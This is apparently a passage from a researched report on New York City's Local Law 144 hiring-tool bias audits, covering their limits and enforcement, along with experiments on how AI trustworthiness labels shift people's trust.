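Auditors give a similar account of the law's scope. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 experts and practitioners and concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so far that most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors would gain business from a broader law, so they aren't neutral on this point. But the three-part test supports their account, because it depends on how an employer describes its own decisions.

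If employers decide whether to publish, the published audits may show better results than audits overall. Suppose 100 employers each use one covered tool, and half of the tools have a ratio below 0.8. If a fifth of the employers with good results publish them, and only one employer with bad results does, readers will see ten good audits and one bad one. The same kind of selection distorted the law school records. Wright and colleagues suggest that it may explain why nearly all the ratios they found were above 0.8.

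A larger collection of audits makes this kind of explanation less certain. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours gathering every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, so employers don't hide every bad number. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, about 4% of the ratios were 0.8 or lower. The two findings are compatible because one audit can contain more than 20 ratios. If each ratio independently had a 4% chance of being that low, about 56% of audits with 20 ratios would contain at least one low ratio.

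### Who checks the audits

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly in response to complaints. Job applicants rarely know what software an employer uses or how much it affects the hiring decision, so they have little basis for complaining.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (DLA Piper, 2026) summarises the findings. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had found one problem in the audits posted by 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

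The department's review was a kind of audit, and it gave false assurance about whether companies were following the rules. But the 17 problems are about compliance and don't show that any of the tools discriminated. The Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective", and the department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

Enforcement may now be getting stricter. WilmerHale (2026), in *Don't Try This in New York City*, reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a new research division. The firm lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. In 2025, by contrast, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement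 action under Local Law 144. More inspectors could catch employers that never posted an audit, but audits would still have to measure only what the rules require.

Federal policy is moving the other way. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These are probably the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. The commission has also voted to propose ending employers' reports on the make-up of their workforces (Law360, *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*). Local Law 144 takes its racial and ethnic categories from those reports. The city could still require impact ratios without the guidelines or the reports, but employers might worry less about a ratio of 0.7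 if federal regulators stopped treating it as a warning.

### Audits that measure too little

An audit can follow the rules and still reveal little about the employer that posts it. The rules let auditors pool data from many employers that use the same tool, so an employer may post an audit that includes none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit, and for 62% of the audits they couldn't identify the job.

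Auditors may also use test data when there aren't enough real applicants. About 16% of the reports used test data. In one case the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, and in another every group had exactly the same selection rate. Random scores are unrelated to race or sex, so an audit that uses them will show roughly equal results whatever the tool does to real applicants.

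Using the median as the cut-off is another weak point. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and 51% of the men and 49% of the women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 0.96. But if the employer interviews only the top tenth, and that tenth includes 15% of the men and 5% of the women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33. The published figure is correct, but it is calculated at a cut-off the employer doesn't use.

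Some auditors would like to measure more. The auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. Nine of them called the four-fifths rule a flawed target that they had to address anyway because their clients wanted it.

Pooling can hide discrimination even when all the data are real. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers that used software from pymetrics, which scores applicants on how they play online games. Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is comfortably above the line. An earlier analysis by pymetrics' own researchers had also found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

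Bommasani and colleagues then calculated the ratio for each position separately. They counted a position as harmful to a group if the group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was too large to be due to chance, after correcting for the number of positions tested. By this standard, about 11% of positions were harmful to Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of the applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5% and 15%. If the software had recommended both groups in those positions at the rate of the most successful group, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

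Bana explained how this can happen to the journalist Jackie Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, using a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. With 100 Black and 100 white applicants for each kind of job, the numbers might look like this:

| Job | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Ratio for Black applicants |
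|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70% | 50% | 1.40 |
| Finance | 30% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Both together | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

(Under the law's formula the warehouse audit would divide by the higher rate, so it would show a ratio of 0.71 for white applicants.)

Berkeley's admissions showed the reverse, with the gap mostly disappearing within departments. In both cases the answer depends on the level at which someone adds up the figures, and the right level can't be determined from the figures themselves. Federal hiring guidelines favour analysing each job separately. The city's worked example for pooled data seems to merge all of it, and Bommasani and colleagues want regulators to require a ratio for each position.

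Hiring also involves more than one tool. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) follows candidates through several stages of recruitment at a public employment agency, because the whole process can treat groups unequally even when one tool in it treats them equally. The audits required by Local Law 144 cover only the tool. They also compare applicants only by sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that rejected every applicant over 60 could have perfect ratios.

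### Missing people and missing arrows

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and auditors leave those applicants out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues found that some of this information was missing in 83% of the audits. In several audits, applicants with missing information far outnumbered those without.

To see what the gaps can do, add 40 applicants of unrecorded sex to the earlier example:

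| Assumption about the 40 | Women selected | Men selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 42% | 50% | 0.84 |
| All women, none selected | 30% | 50% | 0.60 |
| All women, all selected | 59% | 50% | 1.17 |
| Half women, none selected; half men, half of them selected | 35% | 50% | 0.70 |

Gerchick and colleagues did this for the published audits that gave the necessary numbers. They first assumed that everyone with missing data might belong to whichever group they were examining, as in the second and third rows, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They then assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, which is closer to the last row, and the share fell to 28%. Both shares include ratios that were already below 0.8.

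The first assumption is deliberately extreme, but Gerchick and colleagues doubt that either one holds in practice. Very small groups add to the uncertainty. If an audit records five Pacific Islanders and selects two of them, their rate is 40%. With 40 people unrecorded, the true rate could be anything from 4% to 93%. So the calculation shows that many apparently good ratios can't support much confidence, though it doesn't show that the tools broke the four-fifths rule.

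An auditor could do better, because the tool's records show whether each of the 40 people who didn't give their sex advanced. Gerchick and colleagues recommend reporting this. Suppose 20 of them advanced. If all 40 were women, the ratio would be 0.89, and if all 40 were men, it would stay at 0.84. But if the 20 who advanced were all men and the 20 who didn't were all women, it would still be 0.60. The extra information is reassuring only if sex had little to do with who advanced among these 40 people, which is close to what the auditor is trying to find out.

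Leaving people out of the ratio is much like leaving an arrow out of a causal graph. The reported 0.84 is right for all 240 applicants only if including the people who didn't answer wouldn't change it. Suppose women with career gaps are less likely to state their sex, and the tool lowers their scores for those gaps. Then the women left out are mostly women the tool rejected, and the ratio looks too good. In the employer's test, the auditor drew no arrow from sex to score and measured no unfairness. Both auditors did the arithmetic correctly, but each favourable result came from an assumption nobody had examined.

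Missing applicants are easier to deal with than missing arrows in a causal graph, though. Local Law 144 requires auditors to state how many applicants they left out, which made it possible to calculate the ranges. There is no such count for the arrows missing from a graph. An employer can also ask more applicants for their sex, whereas finding out whether sex affects a test score may take a separate study.

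### Audits that reach a wrong conclusion

An audit that measures too little may give false assurance if people read more into it than it contains, whereas a missing audit gives none, at least directly. An audit under Local Law 144 can't reach a wrong verdict, because the law only requires it to report ratios.

Some auditors and vendors present audit results as a verdict on the tool. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor who declared that tools had "passed", including some for which most applicants' demographic data were missing. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on anything. Another audit used only test data and marked every result green. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The audits couldn't justify such statements, though the tools may still have been fair. Measuring how much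 these labels affect people's trust would require experiments.

Showing that an audit's verdict is wrong requires better evidence about the same tool, and the pymetrics study comes closest to providing it. Its overall ratios were accurate but could have given people false reassurance. But the data are from 2018 to 2022, before the law took effect, and Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs. Under American law, a low ratio can prompt an investigation, but it doesn't show on its own that an employer acted illegally.

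None of these studies reports a deployed system that passed a causal fairness audit because of a graph later shown to be wrong. Audits under Local Law 144 couldn't provide such a case because they don't use causal graphs. The two COMPAS studies that reached opposite conclusions about race are partly similar, but nobody has established which graph is right, and both were researchers' analyses, not audits that a court relied on.

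The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that the problem is rare. A case would come to light only if a company used a causal audit and published its graph, and someone else had independent evidence about one of its arrows. Hiring may eventually provide a test. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes a counterfactual audit that would be compatible with the law's impact ratios. Employers who adopted such an audit would have to make assumptions about what race and sex cause, which current audits avoid.

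### What publication made possible

Nearly everything critics know about these audits comes from the audits themselves. Gerchick and colleagues could recalculate ratios because employers had to post them, and the Comptroller's staff could recheck 32 companies because their audits were public. Without the law, most of those companies would probably have published nothing, and outsiders would have had to rely on the vendors' claims. Researchers can now also compare tools and auditors using the dataset that Gerchick and colleagues assembled and released.

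The law's supporters expected published audits to help applicants choose where to apply and to push employers towards fairer software. Wright and colleagues think it is impossible to know whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination, because so few employers publish audits and each decides for itself whether to. Even when an audit is published, an applicant who needs a job may not be able to turn one down over a ratio of 0.75.

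Simple changes would make the published record more useful. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and some employers replace last year's audit with a new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before Gerchick and colleagues had saved a proper copy, and they found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. They recommend that employers file each audit with the city before using a tool, which would also make it clearer who is complying. A public register could also hold causal graphs, if employers ever had to commit to a graph in advance.

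Publishing audits lets readers check only what the rules require employers to post. Nobody could have found the pymetrics pattern in a pooled table of ratios. Bommasani and colleagues found it because the company gave them records of individual applications, under an agreement that did not let it edit or block the research. They acknowledge that their results may discourage other vendors from granting similar access, and suggest that legislators consider making it compulsory.

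## Experiments on trust: how people respond to certified AI

Some auditors in New York declared that hiring tools had "passed", and a verdict like that does most of its harm if people believe it. Several experiments with general certificates of trustworthiness for AI bear on whether a label makes people trust a system more, whether it makes them trust systems that don't deserve it, and whether people change their minds after seeing a system make mistakes.

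A fairness label can raise people's trust in a tool, and that trust can be justified. Suppose 100 employers each use a different hiring tool, and 60 of the tools are fair. An auditor with a good causal graph certifies 54 of the fair tools and 4 of the 40 unfair ones. A second auditor, whose graph leaves out the arrow from sex to test scores, certifies the same number of fair tools but 36 of the unfair ones.

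| Auditor's graph | Fair tools among those with a label | Fair tools among those without one |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 54 of 58 (93%) | 6 of 42 (14%) |
| Missing an arrow | 54 of 90 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

Applicants are right to trust the labelled tools more with the good graph, but with the other graph a labelled tool is no more likely to be fair than any other, so the extra trust is misplaced. A questionnaire that measures only how much the label raised trust could give the same result in both cases. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about research on AI systems that explain their outputs in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. They want people's trust to match what a system can do, and note that researchers often measure this with overall trust ratings unconnected to evidence of performance.

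### A Swiss label on imaginary systems

For an early study, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people with no expertise in AI and surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, matched to the census by age and gender. They used a real certificate, the Digital Trust Label of the Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation. To earn it, a company must satisfy outside auditors on 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and "fair user interaction".

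Each survey respondent chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations, and rated their trust in an imaginary system for each from 0 to 100. They then read about the label and rated the same systems again as if they had earned it. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes uses. Willingness to use the AI rose by about 8 points for high-stakes uses and 5 for low-stakes uses. In hiring it rose from 36 to 64, but these figures are probably medians, and only 66 people had chosen hiring.

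Scharowski and colleagues report standardised effects between 0.27 and 0.51, which they call small to medium. Each is the average change in ratings divided by the spread of those changes. Dividing by the spread of the ratings themselves, which was larger, gives effects between about 0.18 and 0.30.

Even these figures may be too high, because no comparison group rated the systems twice without a label. Some respondents may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The Swiss Digital Initiative paid part of the survey's costs, although the researchers say they worked independently.

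Some of the interviewees worried about misplaced trust themselves. They said that a label without any figures for accuracy could lead to "blind trust".

### Comparing people who saw a label with people who didn't

*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with separate groups. The first had 128 participants and the second 232, recruited through social media and direct messages. Most were young and well educated. Participants imagined applying to a company that uses an AI system called MyJob to decide whom to interview. Some also saw a certificate for trustworthy AI. Everyone then rated MyJob's competence, its goodwill and integrity, and their own intention to use such systems, on scales from 1 to 7.

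The same label raised trust in MyJob's competence by 0.95 points in the first experiment and by 2.06 in the second. It's unclear why the effect doubled, since both experiments used the same imaginary system and recruited participants in the same way. Neither figure is therefore a safe guide to the size of the effect.

The second experiment also included a more detailed label, which listed seven principles of trustworthy AI and raised trust in MyJob's competence by 2.63 points. The label named what the certifiers had supposedly checked but gave no results, so people trusted MyJob more without learning how well it worked.

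The third experiment is more informative, because its 846 participants came from a sample chosen to represent the British population. Each person rated two imaginary systems, A and B. One group saw the detailed label on system A only, and the other group saw no labels. The table gives the average ratings.

| Rating, from 1 to 7 | A with label | A without label | B, rated by people who saw A's label | B, rated by people who saw no label |
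|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 5.06 | 4.27 | 3.92 | 4.21 |
| Goodwill and integrity | 4.69 | 3.75 | 3.53 | 3.66 |
| Intention to use | 4.04 | 3.40 | 3.03 | 3.32 |

The label's effect on ratings of system A, divided by the spread of those ratings, was about 0.65 for competence, 0.8 for goodwill and integrity, and 0.4 for intention to use. The effect was about as strong for high-stakes systems, which judged job and university applications, as for low-stakes ones, which recommended music and television series. Scharowski and colleagues had found larger effects when the stakes were high.

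The label on system A also made people trust system B less. Ratings of system B's competence and of people's intention to use it each fell by about 0.3 points, while ratings of its goodwill and integrity fell so little that the drop could be due to chance. The researchers presented the two systems in random order, so half of the labelled group may have rated system B before seeing a label. If so, the true effect may be larger.

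This side effect could hurt honest companies. A wrong causal graph can make a fair tool look discriminatory and fail its audit. The company would then have no label, and its certified competitors would make it look worse. In the example of the 100 hiring tools, extra distrust of unlabelled tools is reasonable if the auditor's graph is good, because only 14% of those tools are fair, but not if the graph is missing the arrow.

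### Red, yellow and green

Scharowski and colleagues point out that the absence of a certificate is ambiguous, because the system may have failed an audit or never been audited. The New York employers who posted no audit left a similar ambiguity. A graded label avoids this problem because a product that does badly still carries a label.

In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 German speakers in Germany and Austria pictures of imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants. Each product had a red, yellow or green light, or no label. Participants read that the colour showed how well a product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI, but Pfeuffer had assigned the colours at random.

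Trust, intention to use the products and willingness to pay for them all rose from red to yellow to green. Pfeuffer reports the results as Bayes factors, which show how much better the data fit a model in which the label matters than one in which it doesn't. The Bayes factor for trust was about 7 × 10²³¹, which leaves no real doubt that the colours affected the ratings. However, a Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect.

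Participants trusted unlabelled products about as much as those with a yellow light. In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) tested similar labels for data security and privacy and got the same result. Pfeuffer considers this a bias and wants the law to require graded labels. However, a middling rating seems a sensible guess for someone who knows nothing about a product.

People who said they knew more about AI followed the colours more closely, trusting green products more and red ones less. Pfeuffer treats this finding with caution because ratings near the bottom of the scale had little room to fall. If the finding is correct, teaching people about AI could make an accurate label more useful and an inaccurate one more misleading.

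These experiments show that labels raise trust, but they can't measure misplaced trust directly, because the systems were imaginary and the labels on them were neither true nor false. Pfeuffer's experiment comes closest, since people responded to colours that meant nothing. But they had no better information and no reason to think the researcher was misleading them, whereas a sceptical buyer could look up a real product's reputation.

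### When a certified system makes mistakes

To measure misplaced trust, researchers have to let people use a system that works badly. In one online experiment, 644 people used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of the research by the consultancy OwnYourAI, reports that the researchers varied both whether the AI was certified and whether it was reliable. Some people therefore received a certified but unreliable system, and the certificate was misleading if they took it as a sign of good performance.

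Before using the AI, people gave certified systems an average trust rating of 3.53, compared with 3.19 for uncertified ones. Their vigilance, or watchfulness for errors, was 3.67 for certified systems and 3.87 for uncertified ones. OwnYourAI calls the difference in trust a 10.7% increase, but percentages mean little on a rating scale. If the scale ran from 1 to 5, renumbering it from 0 to 4 would turn the same difference into a 16% increase. The summary gives no standard deviations, so it's hard to compare the size of this effect with those de Almeida and colleagues found.

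After people had used the AI, its reliability mattered most, and certification no longer had a direct effect on their trust or vigilance. Certification still lowered trust indirectly when the system was unreliable, because a certified system fell further short of people's expectations and disappointed them more. People did correct themselves in this experiment, and a company that put a certificate on an unreliable product could end up with less trust than it would have had without one.

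OwnYourAI also reports that certification helped people rely on AI more appropriately, because users of an unreliable system followed its correct advice more often if it was certified. This finding is less reassuring than it sounds. People who follow all advice more often will follow correct advice more often too. Suppose a user disagrees with the AI in 20 cases with two possible answers, and the AI is right in 12 of them:

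| | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Right answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertified AI | 6 of 12 | 2 of 8 | 12 of 20 |
| Certified AI | 9 of 12 | 5 of 8 | 12 of 20 |

The user of the certified AI follows more correct advice but also more wrong advice, and gets no more answers right. To show that a certificate improves people's judgement, researchers also need to report how often participants rejected wrong advice, and the summary doesn't give this figure.

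### True but incomplete information

Accurate labels can also help people choose well. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested this with accurate quality scores instead of certificates. Participants worked on three kinds of task, including spotting fake hotel reviews. In each of ten rounds, they could make a decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. The researchers varied how many of the systems were low-quality and how much participants could find out about them.

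A system's quality depended on its accuracy score and on the quality of its data, which determined how well it would handle new cases. Some participants saw no scores, some saw only the accuracy score, and one group saw both the accuracy and data quality scores.

Participants who saw neither score used AI too little when few of the systems were bad, and too much when many were. They improved only slightly over the ten rounds. Seeing only the accuracy score helped people avoid bad systems, enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. It helped less when bad systems were very common.

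People with full information, who saw both scores, avoided the bad systems, but they handed over only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. As a result, they earned about 20% less than if they had handed over every decision. Erlei and colleagues suggest that risk aversion may be one reason for their reluctance.

The accuracy score was useful, though incomplete, because it was true and correlated with quality. An audit that reports no unfairness without mentioning its causal graph is also incomplete, but its verdict may be false. Erlei and colleagues cite research from other markets that found both benefits and drawbacks to publishing quality ratings. Posted hygiene grades led restaurants to improve their practices and drew customers to the cleaner ones. Public report cards in healthcare influenced patients' choices, but they also gave providers a reason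 to avoid risky patients, whose poor results would lower the providers' scores. A company that picks a favourable causal graph would be gaming its audit in a similar way.

The experiments broadly agree that people respond to labels and scores when they can't judge a system themselves, so a label can improve or worsen their choices depending on whether it is accurate. The evidence that accurate labels help is more direct, because Erlei and colleagues measured the quality of people's decisions. Most of the evidence that inaccurate labels do harm comes from ratings of trust, and in the bacteria experiment the extra trust disappeared once people interacted with the system.

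### Why experience may not correct a fairness label

People who used the unreliable bacteria AI could evidently tell that it was making mistakes, but an unfair decision is much harder to recognise. A woman rejected by the employer whose test gives men two extra points sees only the rejection. Nobody can show her the score she would have had as a man, so she doesn't see a mistake.

The employer sees many decisions, but it learns only how well the people it hired do their jobs, not how the women it rejected would have done. If the test's extra points lead it to hire some weaker men, it may eventually notice that they perform worse than the women with the same scores. But it would have to make that comparison, and a certificate saying that the test is fair gives it less reason to do so.

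Job applicants also rarely get to learn from repeated use, since they may encounter a given hiring tool only once. They usually can't choose a different one, either. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, people improved only a little even though they made several decisions with the same kinds of systems.

So the finding that experience outweighs certification may not apply to fairness. Misplaced trust in a fairness label could last much longer than misplaced trust in an AI that misidentifies bacteria.

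### What nobody has tested

None of these experiments tested a fairness audit, and none told people that a result depended on a causal assumption. Fairness was at most one item in a longer list. The detailed label in the experiments by de Almeida and colleagues included it among the seven principles, so fairness's share of the label's effect is unknown. Erlei and colleagues explicitly left fairness out of their measure of quality.

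The Swiss label came closest. Its criteria for fair user interaction require companies to treat all users equally and not to use data to discriminate in prices or services. But only 2 of the 12 interviewees said this part of the label meant what they had expected, compared with 11 for security. One interviewee asked what "fair" was supposed to mean. The sample is too small for the exact numbers to matter much, but the interviews suggest that people could read more into a fairness label than its auditors had checked, even if the audit contained no mistakes.

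The participants were also members of the public. Employers, regulators and judges are more likely to act on a causal audit. They may be more sceptical, or have lawyers and statisticians who are, but an employer who has already bought a tool has a reason to believe a favourable audit of it.

To test false assurance directly, researchers could describe the employer's test to participants and show them an audit that found no discrimination. One group would see only the verdict. A second would also read that the verdict depends on the assumption that sex has no effect on test scores, and a third would see a range of results instead of a single verdict. The assumption would be true for half of each group and false for the other half. All participants would see the average scores of men and women so that they could check the assumption.

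The important comparison would be between the version where the assumption is true and the version where it is false. Suppose people who see only the verdict rate their trust at 5 out of 7 in both. If the extra sentence lowers trust to 3 when the assumption is false and leaves it at 5 when it is true, readers are using the sentence to tell good audits from bad ones. If trust falls to 4 in both versions, the sentence has only made people more cautious, and they will also start to reject fair tools. This is a real possibility, since the people who saw both scores still used good AI systems too little.

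The same design could test whether readers notice when auditors follow Zanna and colleagues' recommendation to report finding no pathway from race instead of no effect. The difference matters to a statistician, but other readers might take either wording to mean the system is fair.
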